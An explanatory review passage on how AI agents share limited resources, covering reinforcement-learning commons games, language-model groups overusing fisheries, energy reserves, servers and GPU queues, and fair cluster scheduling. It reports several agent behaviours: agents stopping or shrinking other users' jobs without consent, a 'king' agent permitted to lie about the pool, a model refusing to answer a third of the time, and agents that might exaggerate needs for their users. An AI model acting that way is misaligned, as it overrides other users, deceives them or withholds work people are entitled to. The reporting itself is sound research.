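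Hughes and colleagues tested the formula in Harvest, where agents are tempted to take too much, and in a second game, Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if pollution in a nearby river stays low. Cleaning the river takes time and earns no reward, so a selfish agent prefers to pick apples while others clean.

Guilt improved cooperation in Cleanup, but envy did not. An agent that picks apples while others clean collects more reward than they do, and guilt penalises it immediately, long before the pollution reduces its own harvest. Envy gives an agent a reason to stop others from picking, which does not clean the river. In Harvest, envy helped more than guilt, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent punished those that took too much.

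The formula requires agents to observe one another's rewards. It also has to run on every device that matters, but an owner who removed the guilt term from one agent would increase that agent's harvest at the others' expense.

### Training all agents on one fair objective

Xu and colleagues go further and give all agents the same objective, the α-fair sum of everyone's expected long-run rewards. A higher α gives more weight to gains for agents with low rewards.

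The agents update one after another in random order, and each takes into account the changes earlier agents made. Xu and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of this process, the objective never falls and the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. Because the agents share the same objective in this game, the equilibrium means only that no agent can improve the group's objective alone. An agent might still collect more apples for itself by deviating.

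In Harvest, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the plain total, and divided them more equally. In Cleanup, the fair versions barely increased the total, and an older method based on proportional fairness did better. A higher α generally made the outcome more equal, but training became unstable when α exceeded 1. This is because agents with high rewards then have almost no weight, so the updates depend on the worst-off agent, and a single agent that fails to explore can disrupt learning for the whole group. The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state of the game, whereas Perolat and colleagues' agents saw only what was near them.

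### Taking turns by a meaningless signal

*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) kept the rewards the same and changed what the agents could observe. The agents fish from a common stock, using a model based on commercial fisheries. In each step, an agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the size of the stock. It sees only its own last effort and catch, not the stock, the other agents or how many agents there are.

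The stock survives constant fishing if the agents' average effort stays below a limit m, which depends on the size of the unfished stock relative to the number of agents. At m = 1, full effort by every agent is just enough to wipe out the fish, and at m = 0.5, an average effort above 50% eventually does so. Four agents at m = 0.5 learned to fish constantly at about 40% effort. If one switched to full effort, the average would rise to 55% and the stock would die out, so each agent has some reason to hold back. In a group of 64, the same change would raise the average by less than one percentage point. Each agent can then ignore its own effect on the stock, and the group is much more likely to destroy it.

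The added signal was a number that every agent could see, cycling through a fixed range such as 1 to 4. It contained no information about the fish, but the four agents learned to use it. Two fished on the odd numbers and the other two on the even ones. With two agents and a cycle of three numbers, the agents took turns fishing on the first two numbers and both rested on the third, which let the stock recover.

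Across groups of 8 to 64 agents, the signal raised the total catch by 258% on average. It also let the stock survive across a 46% wider range of scarcity on average. The average gain in catch is so large mainly because agents without the signal exhausted the stock early in some scarce settings. The largest gain was 3,306%, but the gain fell below 10% when fish were plentiful.

Unlike in ALOHA-Q, the length of the cycle does not have to match the number of agents. With 32 agents, a cycle of 16 numbers raised the catch by 263% and one of 48 numbers by 474%. This makes the method easy to apply, since a date or a clock could serve as the signal. But the method depends on the learning algorithm. Danassis and colleagues used one that limits how much a policy can change in each update. With another common algorithm, the agents never learned to fish sustainably, with or without the signal.

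Of the methods so far, only two leave the agents selfish.

| Method | What it changes | Does each agent still maximise its own harvest? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out beam | Available actions | Yes |
| Common signal | What agents observe | Yes |
| Inequity aversion | Each agent's reward | No |
| Alpha-fair training | Each agent's reward, now shared by all | No |

The last two show what a designer who controls every agent can achieve, but they do not predict what happens when agents have different owners who each want as much as possible.

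### A learned rule for sharing with people

A designer can change how the resource is handed out instead of changing the agents. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), an AI system learned an allocation rule that the researchers then tried on groups of four people playing for money.

The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the rule gives every player some amount from the pool. Each player keeps part of it as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40% before it rejoins the pool. The pool can never exceed 200, and if it reaches zero the game is effectively over. If the rule hands out the whole pool, the players have to return about 143 of the 200 units (71%) to refill it, and can keep about 57 in total.

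Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with three simple ones. The equal rule gives every player a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule divides the pool according to how much each player returned in the last round. The mixed rule is the average of the two.

When the pool is below its maximum, each returned unit grows to 1.4 units. Under the equal rule, the player who returned it gets a quarter of that, or 0.35, in the next round, so a selfish player returns nothing. Under the proportional rule, the player gets all 1.4 units. But under this rule, a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so has nothing to return and is shut out for the rest of the game.

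To train the new rule, the researchers first recorded several hundred games and built neural networks that imitated how people had played. A reinforcement learning agent then practised on these virtual players, with their total earnings, not equality, as its reward. Forty human groups played 40 rounds under each rule.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted | Games in which it lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of earnings |
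|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Total earnings under the learned rule were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The equal rule produced equal earnings mostly because everyone earned little. The proportional rule kept the pool from running out but often left it to a single player.

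In games that lasted to the end, higher total earnings went with more inequality under the proportional rule and less under the learned rule. The learned rule shared the pool more evenly when it was full and, when it was low, favoured players who returned a lot. A player who returned nothing typically got nothing for one to five rounds, then a generous offer.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula that does much the same. It mixes the equal and proportional rules, with the weight on equal shares set to

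w = (R/200)^22

where R is the size of the pool. At 200 units the shares are equal. At 190 the weight on equal shares is 32%, at 180 it is 10%, and at 150 it is almost zero. The exponent has to be high because players who return to a small pool would get too little to take part properly.

In a second experiment with new groups, the formula and the AI rule produced similar total earnings, both higher than under the proportional rule, and the formula divided earnings the most equally of the three. A retrained version of the AI rule later produced higher total earnings than the formula but again divided them less equally. Players said they preferred the formula and found it fairer and easier to understand. However, the comparison was not quite even, because they had read an explanation of how the formula worked but knew only the goal of the AI rule.

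The results also persisted as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained rule and fell under the proportional one. However, the game is easier to manage than a real fishery because nobody can take anything from the pool without permission. A fishery authority would first need a way to enforce its quotas.

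### Groups of language models

Language models can also play such games. Unlike the Harvest agents, they do not usually learn between rounds, but choose each action from written instructions and the current state. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, introduced the best-known test, GovSim. Several copies of a model shared a fishery, a pasture or a river that they could pollute, and could talk between rounds. Most of the models exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of the group's actions.

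Newer models still fail when the resource is scarce. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of a model the role of households with solar power. Each household had its own battery and could draw on a shared reserve at night. The reserve refilled fastest when half full, at 30 of 60 kWh, and not at all when empty. Each copy was told to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. The copies could not communicate.

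The households together needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The experimenters varied only how fast it refilled. They measured the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means that no round ended with the reserve less than half full.

| Fastest refill (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
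| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet their needs but overused it otherwise. At the slowest refill rate, 29 of 30 runs left the reserve practically empty. The shortage was small enough that each household could have covered its share by using 0.46 kWh less per night, under 5% of its demand. Instead, the models kept requesting more than the reserve could replace, and then had to buy most of their backup electricity in the second half of the run.

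Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated an approximate equilibrium for households that care only about their own supply. These households preserve the reserve if they value each round 5% less than the one before, but drain it about as badly as the models did if they value it 10% less. A benefit twelve rounds away counts for 54% of its immediate value at 5%, compared with 28% at 10%. The models behaved like impatient households, although poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern.

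With a higher reasoning setting, Gemini's gap at the slowest refill rate fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but the gaps for GPT and Grok did not change significantly.

### When one agent has more power

All households in the energy experiment had equal access. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models in groups where one agent had more power than the other three. The group shares a pool of 120 dollars, and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to 120, so the agents can together take 60 dollars per round indefinitely. An agent earns a third of a dollar for each dollar it takes, and each dollar left in the pool earns all four agents a quarter of a dollar each.

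When the agents have equal power, each can take up to 30 dollars. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that is left. In a final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie. The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds in five runs per model.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
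|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these models sustained the pool when they had equal power. They appear to do much better than the models in GovSim, but this game is easier because money left in the pool pays everyone immediately. Averaged over all eleven models, the survival rate was 35% lower with a boss than with equal power, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. Earnings also became less equal, by 4%, 15% and 29% respectively.

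A selfish king has good reason to protect the pool. Suppose the other three take 15 dollars each, leaving 75. A king who also takes 15 earns 20 per round, or 240 over the game, while one who takes all 75 earns 25 once and ends the game. GPT-4o-mini as king took 96% of what was left on average, and the pool collapsed in the first round. This was as self-defeating as the impatient households' behaviour. An inability to work out the sustainable amount does not explain it, since the same model answered every question correctly when Borah tested that skill separately.

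Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 sustained the pool under a boss but never under a king, while the older GPT-4o always did. Gemini-3.1-Flash, one of the newer models in the study, matched GPT-4o under a king who could not lie. None of the 2026 experiments described here included the most capable models available by the end of that year.

### Why large groups do worse

Most of these experiments used four agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having each model write a strategy once, as a computer program, instead of asking it for every move. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for some strategies that put the group first and others that put the agent first.

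In their common-pool game, an agent harvests either moderately or intensively in each of 20 rounds, and intensive harvesting takes twice as much. The stock recovers fully each round if everyone harvests moderately, but is gone after one round if everyone harvests intensively. If one agent harvests a full stock intensively while the rest harvest moderately, the next round's stock is 16% smaller in a group of 4 and less than 1% smaller in a group of 64. The agent doubles its immediate harvest in both cases, but it bears almost none of the damage in the larger group.

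Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who occasionally copied the model and the attitude of someone who was earning more. They scored efficiency from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest. With groups of 4, the population settled at 91% efficiency, and 56% of users chose strategies that put the group first. With groups of 64, efficiency was 15%, and 19% of users chose such strategies.

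Copying successful neighbours is a simple form of learning, and here it favoured overuse even though the models could write strategies that sustained the stock. Groups of 64 that used only Claude's or GPT's group-first strategies did well. Groups that used only Gemini's group-first strategies reached only about half the possible score, because those strategies cooperated less readily.

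## AI agents requesting a service of limited capacity

Unlike the fishery in GovSim, a server that receives too many requests in one minute usually has its full capacity back in the next. Its users' problem is how to avoid all sending requests at once. Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar in Santa Fe that W. Brian Arthur used as an example in 1994. Each of 100 regulars enjoys an evening there only if fewer than 60 turn up, and they all decide at the same time, without talking. Any forecast they all share turns out wrong because they all act on it. If they all expect a quiet evening, for example, they all go and the bar is packed.

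### Asking or holding back

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, apply the problem to a service with capacity C. In each round, N agents independently ask for one unit or hold back. If more than C ask, the service overloads.

| | At most C agents ask | More than C agents ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | +1 | −1 |
| Agent holds back | −1 | +1 |

An agent that holds back during an overload therefore scores as much as one that gets a unit when there is room.

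A designer who wants average demand to equal capacity would have each agent ask with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. With three agents and a capacity of 1, this overloads the service in 26% of rounds. Selfish agents would not keep to this probability, because if the other two agents each ask a third of the time, both hold back in 4/9 of rounds and both ask in 1/9, so asking wins four times as often as holding back. Agents that all use the same probability are in equilibrium only when each asks half the time, which overloads the service in half of all rounds. With four agents and a capacity of 2, the overload rate is 31% at C/N and 57% at the equilibrium.

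### How far language models learn

Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language models play this game for 30 to 100 rounds. Each model's prompt gave the number of agents, the capacity, the demand in the last five to ten rounds and the model's own results. The stated goal was to win as often as possible.

AI agents are independent learners only in a weak sense. They can respond to the record in the prompt, but their weights stay fixed, so anything they learn is lost when the conversation ends. No theorem guarantees that they will have low regret. They may also start out too similar. Bandit algorithms on a radio channel come to behave differently because one of them happens to succeed first, but copies of one model that receive the same text choose each action with the same probability. If that probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly all the copies do the same thing.

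Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded the service in 53.8% of rounds, roughly the rate expected at the selfish equilibrium. Larger models, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not be the cause. All these models are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

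### Seven small models

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) ran a larger version with seven agents and capacities from 1 to 6. The agents used older language models (GPT-2, OPT and Pythia) small enough to run on a car or a medical device.

These models did not reason about the game. Each received recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next digit. Outside code added up the probabilities the model gave to every number up to C. The result, f, is the model's forecast that there will be room. The agent then asked with probability

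p · f + (1 − p)(1 − f)

where p is the agent's tendency to follow the forecast. If f is 0.2, an agent with p = 1 asks 20% of the time and one with p = 0 asks 80% of the time. Learning changed only p.

Johnson compared agents at five levels of sophistication. The last column ranks the levels by how often their agents overloaded the service when capacity was well below half the number of agents.

| Level | Models | Do agents adjust p? | Do agents form groups? | Overload when capacity is scarce |
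|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Highest |
| 3 | Different | No | No | Second lowest |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No | Second highest |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | Middle |

When capacity exceeded about half the number of agents, the order changed, and levels 4 and 5 had almost no overload. Johnson concludes that designers should choose simple agents when capacity is scarce and sophisticated ones when it is plentiful.

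The comparison with level 1 is weak support for this, because the designer gives each level 1 agent the asking probability C/N. These agents are not language models working out what to do, while agents at the other levels have to rely on forecasts. At a capacity of 1, level 1 is slotted ALOHA with seven agents at its best sending probability, and it overloads in 26% of rounds.

The effects of learning and diversity are also hard to isolate. All agents at level 3 have p = 1, while those at level 4 start with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some begin by doing the opposite of what their forecast suggests. This can cause overloads before they have learned anything. Diversity raised overload only compared with level 1. Among the agents that learned, those with different models overloaded a scarce service less often than those with identical models.

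Levels 4 and 5 give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the grouping. At a capacity of 2, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points. The agents were usually split into two groups of three with one agent left over, which limited how many moved together. The program assigned agents with similar values of p to the same group, and Johnson leaves open whether real agents would form such groups by themselves.

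### What counts as a win

At level 5 with a capacity of 1, the service overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting while the system fails.

This is overuse, although it looks like capture. An agent that asks for the service can win only in a round without an overload, and just 8.5% of rounds were free of overload. At least nine tenths of the followers' wins must therefore have come from holding back while the service failed, which earned them a point but no service. All seven agents together received at most 8.5 units per 100 rounds, compared with about 40 for the level 1 agents.

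The scoring rule makes such an outcome stable. Suppose two of the seven agents always ask and five never do. The service overloads every time, so the five that hold back win every round. Neither of the other two gains by stopping alone, because demand would then fall to 1 and the agents holding back would lose.

The same rule may explain part of the change that occurs when capacity is about half the number of agents. With seven agents and a capacity of C, C agents win when demand exactly equals capacity, and 6 − C win when one more agent asks and overloads the service. At a capacity of 1, one agent wins without an overload and five win when there is an overload. The numbers are equal at a capacity of 3, and at higher capacities more agents win without an overload. Johnson attributes the change to whether the groups fit within the available capacity.

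Agents that rarely overload a service can still have low throughput. At capacities above 4, the level 5 agents requested an average of only three or four units per round. At a capacity of 6, level 1 agents overloaded the service in 34% of rounds, but even if nobody got anything in those rounds, they received an average of 3.6 units per round, about as many as the level 5 agents requested.

### Trading places in a queue

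Agents can also gain from a rule that lets them change the order of service. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) tested this with three language-model agents, A, B and C, that shared one graphics processor (GPU). Each had a job with a first stage of six hours and a second stage of four. The first 20 hours of GPU time cost $30 an hour and the next 24 cost $150 an hour. Every agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. A stage had to fit within one price period.

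The agents queued in the order A, B, C and returned to the back after each stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. Guarantees were free in one condition and cost $80 in the other.

Without guarantees, the rules lead to a poor result for everyone. All three agents finish their first stage after 18 hours, which leaves only two hours at the low price, too few for a second stage. A second stage at the high price costs $600, but each agent has only $500.

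Across six trials, A used a guarantee in four and chose C each time. C used its own guarantee to move A forward in four trials and B in two. In some trials, A described C as an ally in its written reasoning. A also explained that B was already next in the queue, so a guarantee would have changed nothing. This simpler explanation is enough to account for A never choosing B, without any hostility.

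The table compares the outcome without guarantees, which follows from the rules, with the usual pattern in each condition.

| Guarantee | Order of stages at the low price | Finished both stages | Finished one stage | Finished none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | A, B, C | Nobody | A, B, C | Nobody |
| Free | A, C, A, C | A, C | Nobody | B |
| $80 | A, C, A | A | C | B |

The free guarantee led to capture. Throughput was still as high as possible, since only two complete jobs fit into 20 hours. B could not start because its first stage would have cost $900 at the high price.

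Huang and colleagues report that the fee led to fewer monopolisation failures. In the usual pattern, A had no reason to pay for a second guarantee once its own job was done, so C lost its chance to finish. This did not help B, which needed six cheap hours when only four remained. The run does not count as a failure because the definition requires some of the agents to use up all the cheap hours, and A and C had used 16 of the 20. By the rules of the experiment, the fee reduced the number of finished jobs from two to one, and B got nothing with or without it.

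One of the three jobs had to fail, so the fairest system would have given each agent an equal chance of finishing. Drawing lots for the two places would have done this without reducing the total number of jobs finished.

### Requests that overload a server

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, the agents together requested too much. Five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech shared a server with 20 teraflops of computing power per round. Each requested between 2 and 8 teraflops and produced better work the more it received. If the total requested, X, exceeded 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/X)².

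The total delivered is then 400/X, so it falls as requests rise.

| Total requested | Each agent's share if all ask for the same | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 25 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 2 | 10 |

Each agent still gets the most computing power by asking for 8 units, whatever the others ask for. If four agents ask for 4 units and the fifth asks for 8, the fifth receives 5.6 and the others 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2 units instead of 4. Jain's index is then 1, but half the capacity is lost, as in the commons game.

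The experimenters varied only the wording of the agents' goals. One version put the agent's own quality first and avoiding an overload second. Another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. Each version ran for five rounds, with three repetitions.

The second and third versions led to less overload than the first, but none eliminated it. After each round, the agents received a report of everyone's allocation and how much the server had cut. Some still left it to the others to reduce their requests.

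In their experiments on selfish strategies, Huang and colleagues similarly found that written warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often not enough when unfair behaviour was advantageous and nothing in the environment prevented it. Such appeals are fragile because, under the server's formula, an agent that obeys gets less whenever another does not. If the server instead divided its capacity by max-min fairness, as fair queueing does on an Internet link, an agent that asked for 8 units while the others asked for 4 would receive 4, and the others would lose nothing. Schedulers for language-model servers can enforce limits of this kind without relying on the agents' cooperation.

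### New capacity left unused

Groups of agents can also leave a working service idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each. In each of four rounds, the agents chose server A, server B or waiting. Server B could complete two jobs per round throughout. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then complete six per round. When a server received more requests than it could handle, a lottery determined which jobs it completed, so crowding did not slow it down.

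All agents read the same status report, which was two rounds out of date. After server A recovered, the report kept listing it as down until the deadline. To use A, the group had to discover that it worked, act on the discovery, and divide the remaining jobs between the servers.

The agents rarely discovered server A without help. In one test with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the program sent every agent to server B for two rounds, then let the 12 with unfinished jobs choose. With the basic instructions, or with an added reminder of the rules, none of 1,152 choices went to A. The experimenters then added 69 words explaining that A might be unavailable at first and recover later. When the status report also gave a separate observation time for each server and marked its figures as delayed, 58% of Luna's choices and 99% of Haiku's went to A. With the same explanation but a shorter report,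 about 1% did.

An agent also has a selfish reason not to test A. If A is still down, the agent that tries it wastes a round, while the others find that out without wasting one.

In another test, news of a success created a new problem. Nine agents had unfinished jobs and one round left, and the experimenters told all of them that a request to A had just succeeded. The group would have completed eight jobs if six or seven agents had chosen A and the rest B. The table shows the average number it actually completed.

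| Model | Without the news | With the news | With the news and a private random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | About 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | About 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the news, nearly every agent from four of the five models chose server A. Three of the nine requests to A failed, while server B stood idle. Gemini's agents used both servers but sent too many requests to the smaller one.

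Selfishness does not explain the rush to A. When the other eight agents all choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. Selfish agents who knew the capacities and the number of competitors would each choose A with probability 0.81 in the symmetric equilibrium, and would complete 7.29 jobs on average. If all agents use the same probability, the highest average is 7.40 jobs, at a probability of 0.74. The agents did not know how many others remained, but when Ezaki and colleagues told Haiku's agents the number, all of them still chose A.

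The more likely cause is that the agents were copies that had received identical text. Private random numbers allowed them to act differently. The prompt did not say what the numbers were for, but Sol's agents began choosing B only when their number was 0.7 or higher. Almost all of Luna's and Haiku's agents still chose A. Opus refused to answer a third of the time when the number was present, which lowered its result.

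A further test confirmed that it mattered that agents saw different numbers, not just that they saw a number. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, Sol completed 5.12 jobs and Gemini 5.50. When each agent in a group saw a different number from the same set, both completed 7.25. The overall share of requests to A hardly changed.

This does not necessarily contradict the fishing experiment by Danassis and colleagues, in which a number that everyone could see greatly increased the catch. Those agents had trained separately over many games, so each could learn its own response to the number. Copies of one model that act only once do not have these learned differences.

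Explicit rules did not always increase completions. When agents with a number below 0.22 had to choose B and the rest could choose freely, Haiku's completions rose from 6.00 to 7.33, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of Luna's free agents also chose B. A rule that fixed every agent's choice raised the average to 7.46 for Sol and Haiku.

Crowding leaves jobs unfinished only when time is short and demand is high. Luna's and Haiku's groups completed every job when they had six jobs left instead of nine, or two rounds instead of one.

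### One agent per person

The agents in these experiments each had a single job or one simple choice. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied more realistic work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They compared a single agent that serves all users with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Three of their four test environments make up MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios.

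In the shared-budget environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of computing jobs overnight. The jobs share a budget of tokens, the units of text that language models process, which is too small to run them all. In one example, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The agents can start, cancel, pause or shrink jobs. Each researcher explains what matters by describing deadlines and consequences, without giving numerical values.

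The score is the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible plan.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages between agents | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Separate agents achieved less than half the value that a single agent did, even when they could talk. Much of the problem was inaction, rather than agents grabbing as much of the budget as possible for their own users. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also scored lower when they spent tokens on jobs they did not finish.

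Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so banning it could lower the total unless there is another way to decide which jobs to drop. Opus 5 also divided the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models, as measured by Jain's index.

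The comparison does not isolate the effect of divided loyalties, because the single agent reads every user's request, whereas each team agent starts with only its own user's. The single agent can therefore rank all the jobs without asking anyone. Part of the gap reflects missing information, which is consistent with the large difference that messages made.

### A leader or a list of priorities

Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader to the Claude teams, an extra agent with no jobs of its own and instructions to maximise the value of completed work. Either only the leader could change jobs, or it could only give advice. In both cases, teams with a leader did better than teams without one at every size. When the leader also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with 4 or 8 users outperformed the single agent, but teams with 16 users did not.

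The success of a purely advisory leader suggests that the teams mainly lacked someone to set priorities, and that this person did not need the power to enforce them. A second environment supports this. In it, four users each want a software fix included in a release, but their agents share one or two test machines and do not have enough time to test all four fixes.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
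|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 92% | 93% |
| One agent per user | 81% | 78% |
| One agent per user, with a leader, a stated order and the last fix dropped | 97% | 97% |

Without help, the teams put only 19 to 49% of pairs of fixes in order of value, compared with at least 97% for the single agent. Telling agents the order mattered more than giving them a leader. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader as with one, and so did Sonnet 5 agents if their instructions also said to drop the last fix. The results with these aids come from only five runs per scenario.

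In a third environment, agents for urgent patients had to find appointments at a fully booked clinic and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them, though both could read shared patient notes. More specific instructions, such as to book a same-day visit before ending the call, raised the success rate of teams with messages from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single central agent.

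These instructions worked better than Huang and colleagues' appeals, probably because they gave directions to agents that were willing to cooperate, whereas an appeal to restraint requires an agent to accept less than it could get. The simulated users also described their needs honestly. If a leader ranks jobs by how important they sound, real users have a reason to exaggerate, and an agent trying to get the best result for its user may exaggerate for them.

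## Dividing a computing cluster among its users

A computing cluster is a group of machines that many users share. Users tell a scheduler what their jobs need, and the scheduler decides who gets what, so no user can take machines directly. A self-interested user can still gain by misreporting those needs or choosing when to ask.

### How users gamed earlier schedulers

Slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, describe two cases of users gaming allocation rules. One cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" tasks, which process pieces of a dataset, and "reduce" tasks, which combine the results. Users who found the map quota too low ran map tasks in slots meant for reduce tasks. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for instance 80% of the time, so some users kept machines busy with loops that did nothing.

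A scheduler that maximises utilisation is also easy to cheat. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and two users each need one processor and 2 GB per task. Memory runs out at 50 tasks, leaving half the processors idle, and utilisation is the same however the tasks are divided between the users. If one user claims to need two processors per task, that user's tasks appear to use twice as many processors per gigabyte. The scheduler therefore gives that user almost the whole cluster, although the extra processors do no useful work.

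Many clusters divided each machine into identical slots and gave users equal numbers of slots, even though tasks differ in what they need. In experiments by Ghodsi and colleagues, too few slots per machine left capacity idle, while too many overloaded the machines.

Another simple rule is to equalize the sum of each user's shares of all resources. On a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB, suppose user 1 needs 2 processors and 2 GB per task and user 2 needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Under this rule, user 1 gets 30 processors and 30 GB, or 43% of each, and would do better with half the machines and no sharing.

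### Dominant resource fairness

In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed comparing users by the resource each takes the largest fraction of. That resource is the user's dominant resource, and the fraction is its dominant share. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) applies max-min fairness to these shares.

In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. The scheduler repeatedly starts a task for the user with the smaller dominant share. If B goes first, the steps are:

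| Task started | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 3/9 | 6 | 17 |
| A | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 13 |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 1 | 8 |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0 | 4 |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. If each had half the cluster instead, A could run only 2.25 tasks and B 1.5 (counting fractions of a task), so sharing lets each run a third more tasks.

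Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula for the same result. Divide each user's needs by its need for its dominant resource, with everything measured as a fraction of the cluster. A then needs 1/2 unit of processors for each unit of memory, and B needs 1/6 unit of memory for each unit of processors. If dᵢᵣ is user i's scaled need for resource r, the common dominant share is

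x = 1 / (largest total of dᵢᵣ over all users, for any resource r)

The totals are 3/2 for processors and 7/6 for memory, so x = 2/3.

### Why lying does not pay

DRF has three guarantees, and the formula makes each of them easy to see when every user needs some of every resource.

No user does worse than under an equal split, which would give each user 1/n of its dominant resource. Each user's scaled need for a resource is at most 1, so n users' needs for any resource add up to at most n, and x is at least 1/n.

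No user would prefer another's allocation. User A could run more tasks with user B's allocation only if B held more of A's dominant resource than A does. This is impossible because A holds a share x of that resource, and B holds a share of at most x of any resource.

DRF is also strategy-proof. Suppose a lie changes the common share from x to x′. If x′ is no larger than x, the liar gets no more of its true dominant resource than before and can't run more tasks. If x′ is larger, the honest users get more of every resource, including the one that ran out when everyone was honest. That leaves less of it for the liar, who needs it for every task. For example, if A claims to need two processors per task, x falls to 1/2 and A gets 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for 2.25 of its real tasks instead of 3.

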